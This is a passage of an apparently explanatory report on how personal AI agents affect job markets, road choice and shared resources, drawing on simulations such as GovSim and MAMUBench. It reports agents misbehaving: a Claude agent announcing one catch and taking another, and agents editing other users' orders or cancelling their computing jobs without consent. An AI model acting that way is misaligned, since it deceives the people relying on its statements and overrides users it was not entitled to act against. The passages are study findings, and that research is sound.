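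Cui and colleagues studied the launch of the same tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for other letters. Workers who didn't use the tool got less credit for tailoring because employers couldn't reliably tell which letters were theirs. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, so the 36% drop may not fall entirely on people who wrote their own letters.

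### Who loses when letters tell employers nothing

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which cover letters carry no information and everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT. Employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers whose time is expensive lose most, because they can't compete on price.

In the simulation, average pay falls by 5%. Workers lose 4% of their benefit from the market, even counting the effort they save on writing. Employers gain slightly, by less than 1%, because lower pay makes up for hiring less able people. The total loss is only 1%, so most of the harm comes from benefits shifting from able workers to others. The simulation overstates what had happened by 2024, when a good letter still had some value, but it leaves out the time employers spend on extra applications.

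In the real market, Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, completed jobs or pay in the five months after the tool's launch. Employers relied more on workers' reputations, which may have limited the damage. The link between reputation and replies strengthened by 22%. The results don't necessarily conflict, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with different people. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, which makes reputation a poor substitute. Relying on it also favours established workers over newcomers, especially people looking for a first job, who have no ratings.

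### When writing help improves the match

A good programmer who writes poor English may lose work to a worse one who writes well. Writing help can correct this, and Cui and colleagues found that the tool improved the letters of weaker writers most. They also cite work by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton on an older kind of writing aid, which helped people get hired without making employers less satisfied, so employers had apparently been passing over some good workers because of their writing.

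*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements came mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters written by people.

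Before ChatGPT, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data paid more when applicants tailored their applications to the job, but not detectably more when the applications were better in general. Software that corrects an applicant's grammar therefore destroys little information, but software that studies the job for her removes the evidence that she studied it herself. Galdin and Silbert also expect AI to help in less crowded markets, where applicants have more reason to explain which jobs suit them than to outdo one another.

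Shahidi and colleagues see an opportunity for agents to turn plain descriptions of what people want into rankings of thousands of jobs and candidates. A central matching system could then use those rankings to pair people with employers, so applicants would not need to send 100 letters.

### Charging for applications or limiting them

Until such systems exist, Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some of the obstacles that agents remove, by charging fees, setting limits or requiring proof that a person did the work. They also describe a corrective fee already available for a separate problem, the extra traffic that agents bring to websites. The internet company Cloudflare lets site owners charge AI agents for each page the agents collect.

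A fee that covered only the employer's reading time would do little to reduce the number of applications. At £20 an hour, a minute's reading comes to about 33p. When everyone sends 100 applications, each has a 0.1% chance of success, which is worth £5 to an applicant who values the job at £5,000. Keeping everyone to 10 applications would take a fee of roughly £50 per application, because each would then have a 1% chance. Few people without work or savings could pay that.

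A cap of 10 would also cut the reading back to 167 hours, without charging anyone. But it would burden people whom employers often reject, since they need more attempts, and it would fail if an agent could open several accounts. Freelancer.com combines a cap with a fee. In the period that Cui and colleagues studied, members could send 6 applications a month for free, 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. The researchers think these limits may explain why the writing tool didn't cause a large increase in applications.

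A platform can instead cap the number of applicants per job. *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) tested this in a field experiment on an online labour market. The cap reduced applications by 11%, even though employers could lift it with one click, and it had no discernible effect on whether they hired or how well the match worked. This is the strongest evidence for any of these remedies, and it suggests that many of the applications the cap prevented would have been of little use.

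People who apply late bear the burden. Employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* from the Tuck School of Business. With a strict cap on applications per job, the fastest agents could take every place, as they can with gym bookings.

Showing people how many others have applied is a gentler measure, but it doesn't reduce the total number of applications. *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) reports experiments on a large job board in which this information steered people towards less crowded vacancies and also led them to apply more. Agents that all read the same count might all apply to the same vacancy with few applicants, much as drivers who share a traffic forecast can all choose the same quiet road.

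### A few applications marked as preferred

A platform can leave applications unlimited but let each person mark only a few as preferred. With two marks each, the 1,000 applicants in the example would produce 2,000 marked applications, or an average of 20 per job. Employers who read only those would spend about 33 hours in total. A mark still shows interest even when an agent can write a thousand enthusiastic letters, because an applicant who uses a mark on one employer can't use it on another.

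The American Economic Association has for years let candidates for economics jobs send signals of special interest to two employers. These signals disadvantage candidates who misjudge their chances and use both on employers who would never hire them. They also reveal nothing about ability and, like caps on applications, they require limiting each person to one account.

### Employers' own screening agents

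Screening software is the remedy employers can adopt without anyone else's agreement, and many have. Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* reports that more than half of the organisations surveyed by the Society for Human Resource Management used AI in recruiting in 2025. The software can't recover information that application letters no longer contain, even though it can read 100,000 of them cheaply.

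It may also encourage more applications. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a loop in which applicants use AI to get past filters and recruiters respond with more AI filtering. Some fell back on instinct and rejected applications that seemed AI-written, which can penalise people who wrote their own.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found in controlled tests that a model used for screening can favour résumés it wrote over others of equal quality. Applicants could then gain an unfair advantage by guessing which model an employer uses and using it to write their résumé. Changing the screener's instructions or taking a majority vote among several models substantially reduced the bias.

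Some people may not apply at all. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would do the matching. Lower participation would reduce congestion, but nothing suggests that the people who stay away are the least suited to the jobs.

An employer can replace the cover letter with something harder to delegate, such as a supervised test or a short paid trial. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers could do better when AI interviewed them than when a person did. Interviews take applicants' time, so they restore some of the effort that applying used to require, but only if applicants can't send their agents instead.

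Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, analyse how much weight an employer should still give to material that applicants can polish. The more applicants with similar records differ in polishing skill, the closer the best policy comes to judging by work history and qualifications alone. To avoid shutting out everyone with a thin record, they propose that the employer accept people with strong records directly and let some of the others compete through their applications. This would leave newcomers a way in without requiring anyone to read every letter, but nobody has yet tested it with real employers.

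## Route choice when many agents read the same forecast

When agents read the same traffic forecast and crowd onto one road, the harm to other travellers is easy to calculate. The evidence on how agents choose comes from simulations and one experiment with people, not from real traffic.

### Two equal roads

Suppose 100 people travel to work each morning by one of two identical roads. A trip takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each traveller on the road. If they split evenly, every trip takes 20 minutes. If 80 take one road, they need 26 minutes and the other 20 need 14, so the average is 23.6. Compared with an even split, 20 people each gain 6 minutes and 80 each lose 6, a net loss of 360 minutes. With n travellers on one of the roads, the average trip takes

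20 + 0.004 × (n − 50)²

minutes, so doubling the imbalance quadruples the loss.

At an even split, each traveller slows about 50 others by 0.2 minutes each, or 10 minutes in total. The corrective fee is the value of those 10 minutes, which is £2 if people's time is worth £12 an hour. The fee is the same on both roads, so it affects whether people travel but not which road they take. Someone willing to put up with a 25-minute trip gains the equivalent of 5 minutes by going but delays others by 10, so with the fee she would stay at home or leave later.

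When 80 people take one road, the fee should be £3.20 there and 80p on the other. But a traveller has a reason to switch even without a fee, because her own trip would fall from 26 minutes to 14.2. She would save 11.8 minutes, and the other travellers would save the same amount in total. Travellers who look after their own interests should therefore end up close to an even split.

### Agents that would not switch

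Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with AI agents and with 480 people in 36 groups. In their game, a trip takes about 20 minutes on an almost empty road, 60 on a road with half the travellers and 100 on a road with all of them. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose roads for 60 simulated days. Each agent had a record of its last five trips and instructions to consider how other drivers might react. Separately, 240 people played in groups of 20 for 40 days and earned larger bonuses for shorter trips.

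| Daily forecast | Average trip, GPT agents | Average trip, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | not tested |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | 62 min |
| Name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min | not tested |
| The same name, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 min | 62 min |

Without a forecast, the agents moved back and forth between the two roads together. In one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 the other. The next day, all 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, leaving 48 on one road and 2 on the other.

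The warning had the opposite effect, and about 96% of the agents stayed on the same road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Hardly any did, and the pattern still held when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. The agents mostly explained their choices by saying that other drivers would switch. As a result, the predicted crowding did not occur, and the original road stayed crowded.

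The people split almost evenly between the roads under both forecasts they saw. Some nearly always took the road that had been quieter and others nearly always avoided it, so their habits largely cancelled out. Of 100 GPT agents given the warning in groups of the same size, 98 took the previously quieter road on fewer than one day in ten. The variety among people probably helped keep the roads balanced, although the experiment did not isolate its effect.

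### How people gained from the agents' mistake

The other 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the warning. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

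With 15 agents on one road, the five people did best by taking the other, where a trip took 40 minutes. By the last ten days they did so 95% of the time. They could do this without understanding the agents. Most people stayed on a road after a fast trip and left it after a slow one. On average, people guessed that about two thirds of the players were AI, whether the true share was a quarter, a half or three quarters.

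The agents' mistake was therefore a positive externality for people who drove themselves, and it delayed the agents' own users. But it would also delay someone who drove herself and had to use the crowded road, perhaps because she worked beside it. With all 15 agents already on that road, her trip would take 84 minutes.

The researchers first filled the groups that needed more people, so the groups may have differed in ways other than their number of agents. Real navigation apps also use live traffic data and can redirect a driver during a trip, which would probably break up such an extreme split. The experiment is better evidence that agents can misjudge one another than it is of how many minutes commuters would lose.

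### Which models and forecasts made the difference

The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash towards the crowded road, but added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, to their average trips. Their choices favoured one road more heavily but varied less from day to day, and the effects of these two changes on trip time partly offset each other.

More reasoning helped one model but not another. When agents running GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, their average trip with the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92 minutes.

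More information also had mixed effects. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut GPT-5.4 mini's average travel time from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them to the bare name of the quieter road raised it from 64 to 80, as the agents crowded onto that road together. A forecaster could not have predicted these results from the information's accuracy, because every version was accurate about the previous day.

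### Why copies of a model choose alike

Copies of a model that read the same forecast apply the same decision rule to almost the same facts, even if they don't communicate. If the rule gives each copy an 80% chance of taking one road, about 80 in every 100 will take it.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It analyses two firms that hire in random order, one person each, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that both can buy. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the next name on a list whose errors have already influenced the first hire. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would assess the remaining candidates independently.

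Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough for two firms to both choose it, yet leave them with worse hires on average than if both had used their own evaluators. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

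The size of the harm depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses another hiring model and finds no serious risk to overall welfare. Two firms that want the same candidate still hire two people, whereas drivers slow one another down when they take the same road.

Language models are worse than people at avoiding each other's answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people tasks such as naming any city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player of the same kind. Copies of a model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairing different models or making their answers more random reduced the matches, but not to the human level.

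Using agents from different companies may not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' decisions in a simulated financial market. More capable models made more similar trades, and pairs of models from the same company did not trade significantly more alike than other pairs. When the models' shared information was right, their similar trades moved prices towards the true value. But when all of them read the same false commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

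### Overload and underuse in the El Farol bar problem

Economists often study such choices through the El Farol bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. In the original version, as described in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only below a certain attendance. They cannot talk beforehand and can use only past attendance to predict the next crowd. A prediction that everyone shares cannot be right, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet evening and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

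In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran this game with groups of three or four language-model agents. With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds on average. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities the researchers gave the agents. Overload is also an incomplete measure, because a group could avoid it by never going. The most cautious type of agent went without a successful visit for an average of 73.5 rounds in a row.

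Mori and Johnson also show why similar choices cause overload. If N agents each go with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of attendance is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

In the two-road example, if 100 agents each chose a road by an independent coin toss, the average trip would be 0.1 minutes longer than with an even split. A correlation of 0.1 between their choices would increase that delay almost 11 times, to about 1.1 minutes.

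Making agents different does not always reduce overload. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents based on small, old models. The combination of different models and learning from results increased overload when fewer than about half of the agents could be served at once, but almost eliminated it when there was room for more than half.

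In a version where agents could also sense one another's groups, they typically settled into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent on its own. A bloc of three is too large for a resource that serves two but fits one that serves four. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two chargers should run identical cheap software in them. But in the best-performing set-up, each agent decided at random whether to try for the resource, with a probability matched to capacity. Identical software that did not randomise could send all seven cars to the chargers at once.

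The third study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), found waste instead. Nine agents each had one job and a choice of two servers, one that could take six jobs and another that could take two. A status report still listed the larger server as down, but every agent saw a record of a job that had just succeeded there.

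Four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to the larger server, which completed six and turned the rest away. The smaller server was almost idle, so the group fell two jobs short of the possible eight. An agent that joined the others had a 6 in 9 chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had chosen the smaller server. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, leaned towards the smaller server, and its groups completed only 4.9 jobs on average. Telling two of the models how many agents were competing did not solve the problem.

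All three studies measured how well agents spread out, and greater capability does not guarantee that. An agent can correctly work out that a server has recovered and still crowd it, because every other agent has worked out the same thing. (Capacity in these games is unaffected by how much agents used before, unlike a fish stock.)

A more capable agent can become a disadvantage once many people have one. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Each agent on the less popular side gained a point, and the others each lost one. One agent with a stronger Gemini model earned 0.11 points more per round than the ten with a weaker one. With two or three stronger agents the advantage disappeared, and with six they earned 0.33 points less than the others. Six agents that choose alike are always the majority of 11, so they always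 lose. The researchers ran each mix only two or three times, and the single agent's lead could be chance. If the result holds, people who pay for a stronger agent could end up worse off when many others do too.

### Fees, varied advice and random assignment

None of these studies tested a fee. In the game with 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the right fees would roughly double the reward for switching, from the equivalent of 69 minutes to about 138. Agents that ignored a 69-minute saving might also ignore the larger reward. But an agent knows the fee before it leaves, while the time it saves depends on what the others do. If the fee did work, the agents might all move to the cheaper road together, and a fee based on yesterday's traffic would then be highest on the road they had just left. Fees are better suited to reducing the total number of trips than to dividing drivers between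 similar roads.

A forecaster could instead give different agents different information. Ezaki and colleagues tested groups of 20 GPT agents, giving some the warning and the rest yesterday's travel times. With 5 warned agents, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did. About 70% of the agents that saw travel times chose the quieter road, compared with about 4% of warned agents, so a suitable mix brought the share of agents on that road close to half.

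But the right mix depends on the model. With 15 warned agents, the average rose to 80 minutes. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a separate simulation in which GPT agents moved in step when given numerical summaries but not when given histograms. When the pull between agents was stronger, Claude agents showed the opposite pattern, moving in step only when given histograms. A forecaster would have to know which models the agents used and adjust its messages after every model update.

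Random assignment requires much less knowledge. If every agent tossed a fair coin to choose a road, the average trip in the 50-agent game would take 60.8 minutes, compared with 60 at an exactly even split. No user would have a reason to cheat, because neither road would be faster on average when everyone else was tossing coins. If the roads had different capacities, the odds would have to reflect them.

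Having ordinary code make the random draw would be safer than leaving it to the model. In the server study, giving each agent a different random number, without saying how to use it, raised completed jobs from 6 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving the whole group the same number did not reliably help. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server whatever its number. In the experiment by Chong and colleagues, random numbers did not restore the stronger agents' advantage.

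A central coordinator could do better still by assigning each job in turn and keeping count of the places left. On the two roads, this would save only 0.1 minutes per trip compared with coin tosses. On the servers, it could complete all eight jobs, while the best independent random choice averages 7.4. A coordinator is therefore most useful where unused places go to waste, but it has to see everyone's requests.

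Developers have a reason to adopt random assignment even if no rule requires it, because their own users lose most from the crowding. In the groups with 15 agents, assigning routes by coin toss could have cut the agents' trips from 80 minutes to about 62. The five people would have lost their almost empty road, and their trips would have risen from 44 minutes to about 62.

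## Agents of several users drawing on one shared resource

When several users' agents draw on a common-pool resource such as a fishery, each can take a little too much and leave every user worse off, including its own. All the evidence on this comes from simulations with language models.

### A lake that holds 100 tonnes

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. Five users each have an agent that fishes for them. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the 50 tonnes left grow back to 100, and the agents can keep fishing at that rate forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, counting regrowth. In the third month the agents can take only 8 tonnes each, which empties the lake. Each user has then received 32 tonnes in all, less than the 40 tonnes they would have received from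 four months at 10 tonnes.

If S is the stock and H the total catch, next month's stock is

the smaller of 100 and 2 × (S − H).

The stock therefore holds steady only if the agents take no more than half of it. This makes a fixed limit dangerous after one bad month. If the stock has fallen to 80 tonnes and each agent goes back to taking 10, the stock drops to 60, then 20, then zero.

When one agent takes too much, most of the resulting loss falls on other people. Suppose one agent takes 15 tonnes while the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers to only 90 tonnes, and to refill it all five must cut their next catch to 8 tonnes each. Over the two months, the first user gains 3 tonnes and the other four lose 8 between them, a net loss of 5 tonnes. The corrective fee would be worth 1.6 tonnes of fish for every extra tonne taken.

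Selfish agents will not necessarily empty the lake. An agent could take the 60 tonnes that the others leave in the first month, but it would catch as much in six months at 10 tonnes a month. If it expects the others to empty the lake now, however, leaving fish behind would gain its user nothing. Similarly, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) finds that purely self-interested use of a shared energy reserve would sustain it at the study's main setting and deplete it only if the future counted for less. Agents that drain such a reserve therefore also fail their own users.

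### The GovSim experiments of 2024

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested language models on this lake in a simulation called GovSim, with five agents running on the same model. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and could discuss it. A run lasted 12 months unless the stock fell below 5 tonnes, which closed the fishery for good. Two other versions applied the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and a polluted river.

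The researchers ran each model five times in each version. GPT-4o's groups lasted all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus's in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo's in 40%, Qwen-110B's in 20% and GPT-4's in 7%. No other model's groups lasted that long. The small models' groups usually emptied the resource in the first month, after catching 20 tonnes per agent. GPT-4o's agents averaged 66 tonnes out of a possible 120.

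Talking cut overuse by about a fifth among the four models that survived most often, mainly because it let the agents agree on limits at or below the safe catch. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch alone, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of a moral question, "What if everybody does that?", by adding a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The statement also gave the agents the safe limit, so the improvement may have come as much from knowing that limit as from moral reasoning.

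In the test that most resembles the use of a personal agent, a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three simulated months. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 tonnes to 35. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### What later models did

These models are now old, and newer ones have done much better in a similar game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 that doubled each round. Groups running on GPT-5, o3 and three other models kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs, while groups running on o4-mini did so in two.

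The game was also easier than GovSim. An agent earned a point for every $3 it took, but all four agents shared the value of what was left, so taking $3 lowered each agent's score by 0.75 points, including the taker's. The taker gained only 0.25 points in that round, while the other three lost a combined 2.25. In GovSim, agents earn nothing from a fish left in the lake until the next month, so the temptation to take it is stronger and the survival rates are not comparable.

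Borah then let one agent move last and take as much as it liked of what was left. GPT-5's groups now failed in every run, after about four rounds on average, and o3's groups survived in only two of five. Groups of GPT-4o, a much older model, still survived every time. Good behaviour among equals is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when the rules give its user more power than the others.

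Agents do not always need to talk to share a resource well. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion. When agents tried to predict one another, their total catch averaged 207. The total was 400 when each agent instead worked out a division of the catch from facts they could all see, including a public label that told the agents apart. An agent that predicts a copy of itself learns only what it would have thought anyway, whereas copies that start from the same facts can all arrive at the same division.

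Talk also has limits, because agents can break their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game with three agents in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of 0 and took 5. It reasoned that the others had caught nothing, so the total would stay under the 9 fish that the lake could sustain. In another run it announced 2 and took 0, because it didn't trust the others' figures. Neither broken promise endangered the lake, but agents can't plan their own catches well if they believe such announcements.

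### One agent each, or one for everybody

Personal agents are more likely to share a budget or a calendar than a natural resource such as a lake. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this kind of sharing with simulated users in 77 scenarios, 74 of which form a benchmark called MAMUBench. They compared a single coordinator agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The resources were not replenished, so the question was how much each user got before the resources ran out.

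The scenarios fall into four environments:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for computing, which is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their corrections added to shared software before a deadline, but there are too few machines to test them all in time.
- Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, which can see them only by moving somebody's routine appointment.
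- Groups of 4 to 16 people share a food order with a spending cap, or a trip whose cost they must split. One of them has made a particular request.

The table gives results for the two Claude models, with teams whose agents could send messages or leave comments for one another.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Separate agents: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
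| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software deadline | Value of corrections added, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and moved patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Group order or trip | One user's request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best result. One scenario shows why. Four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that language models process, but their jobs need 288 million. All the jobs start automatically and need about 15 hours. Together they use 320,000 tokens a minute, so if nobody steps in, the budget runs out after a little over five hours with most jobs about a third done. As in the lake, splitting the resource this way leaves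 almost nothing of use. The same budget would cover every job of the researcher with the most urgent deadline and half of a colleague's.

Larger teams did worse, partly because a smaller share of their agents took any action. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's acted during the night. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. This pattern is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding whose jobs come first.

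In the clinic, when each patient explained everything in one call, the teams for three of the five models came within about four points of their coordinators. When the facts came in over several calls, sometimes from a relative, every team did worse than its coordinator. GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded with 57% of patients and its coordinator with 93%, while Qwen 3.8 Max's team succeeded with 68% and its coordinator with 76%.

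Messages between agents didn't always help. Opus 5's agents did better without them (81%) than with them (70%) on the same runs, since they could still read shared patient notes. They usually failed by booking an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team missed after scattered calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

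The design of these comparisons somewhat favours the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues selected clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, so that failures would reflect poor coordination rather than the difficulty of the task. They also set the values of the computing jobs, which agents had to infer from what users wrote. But the coordinator won in all four environments, and its lead on the group orders is too large for these choices to explain easily.

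### Why a loyal agent overrides another user

In one food order, four colleagues share $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks in his notes that nobody spend the team's money on expensive gluten-free dishes for him. He wants two side dishes at $15.40, which leaves enough for the others' main courses and brings the bill to $91.90.

Now suppose a colleague's agent wants to add a $7.95 salad. Only 10 cents remain, so the agent can serve its own user by removing one of Darius's dishes. An agent loyal only to that user gives Darius's dinner no weight, and the ordering system lets anyone edit the cart. A well-meaning agent can also override Darius's choice. If it hasn't seen his note, it may mistake his two side dishes for an unfinished order and add the main course he declined.

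In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed an order or booking against the user's request. When Claude agents changed another person's items this way, about 97% of the edits came before any message from that person's agent. The researchers didn't establish how much these edits contributed to the poor results, because agents sometimes corrected them before paying.

Timing was a clearer problem. The user's request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent could see the request when it paid in only 47% to 67%. It honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it could see it, compared with 19% to 36% when it couldn't. Like the agent that moved last in Borah's game, the agent that controlled the payment could decide the outcome for everyone.

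Models also differed in how often they interfered with other people's computing jobs, which any agent could cancel. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, even though the jobs' owners had not agreed to it, because cancelling a less important job can save a more important one.

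### Which fixes worked where

For the computing budget, the best remedy was a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that told the others what to run. Every version of this arrangement beat the leaderless team, by 13 to 57 percentage points, measured as a share of the best possible result. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight with a leader also beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen didn't. Part of the advantage over the coordinator may come from the wording of the instructions, because the leader was told to put the budget where it would do most good, while the coordinator was told only "Do your best for everyone".

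At the software deadline, the team needed clear priorities more than a leader. Both Claude models reached 97% when the team had a leader and a published order of importance, and the last correction was dropped at once. Without the leader, Opus 5's agents did about as well once they knew the order, while Sonnet 5's agents also had to be told which correction to drop.

In the clinic, three instructions raised the agents' success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Agents had to offer urgent patients an appointment that day instead of an alternative, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. The new rates were higher than those of both coordinators, which didn't receive these instructions.

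Instructions did less for group orders. House rules against editing other people's items and paying too early raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Over 90% of the edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. Enforcement in the ordering software worked better, as fines had worked better than a written ban on collusion. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed the first time:

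| Change to the ordering system | Request honoured, Opus 5 | Request honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a designated leader can pay | 47% | 29% |
| No payment while the paying agent has unread messages | 73% | 62% |
| The same, plus visible notes on each item and approval from each person's agent | 79% | 72% |

A leader who hasn't read the messages is no better informed than anyone else, which would explain why that fix failed here.

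### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource, and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
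3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors, who answer to the users or are users themselves, watch the resource and what people take.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems build on smaller groups that run their own affairs.

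Several of the fixes supply a missing condition. The computing system failed the first condition because it let any agent cancel any job, so users had no secure share of the budget. Requiring each person's agent to approve her part of an order gives her that security. It also gives her a say in the final order, but the third condition would require a say in the rules themselves. A leader can settle disputes about priority with little effort, but if the users can't replace or overrule the leader, the arrangement is closer to outside management than to Ostrom's self-government.

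The second condition matters most when a resource shrinks. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents each need 7 tonnes a month, or 35 tonnes in total. A full lake of 100 tonnes can easily supply this. If the lake's capacity falls to 56 tonnes, the safe catch is only 28, and the old rule would destroy the lake. The agents would then have to live on savings or let some agents go without.

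GovSim met the fourth condition by publishing every catch, but *Worse Together* did not test rising penalties. Software could easily apply them, for instance by warning an agent that deletes someone else's item and removing its right to edit if it does so again. But members of Ostrom's communities also usually knew one another and expected to share the resource for years, and such rules can't create those relationships. Agents that meet to plan a single dinner lack that long-term reason to cooperate.

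A single shared agent avoids many of these problems because it receives every request, but each user may have a reason to leave it. If three researchers share an agent and a fourth brings her own, hers can cancel their jobs and take the budget. A shared agent therefore works best where somebody, such as an employer or a clinic, controls access and can require everyone to use it. Users also have to trust it with their private notes and accept that it will sometimes put another person first.

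### No reported case of real depletion

The lakes, budgets, patients and dinners in these studies were all simulated, and none of the studies reports personal agents depleting a real resource. But products that could let this happen already exist. In a November 2026 summary of their work, Paliskara and colleagues point to a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group food order, and to workplace products that put agents in spaces shared by a team. Early failures of this sort should do little lasting harm, since a group that overspends on dinner usually has a new budget next time. They would also give researchers their first chance to check the simulations against real users.

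## Who answers for a personal agent, and who may shut it out

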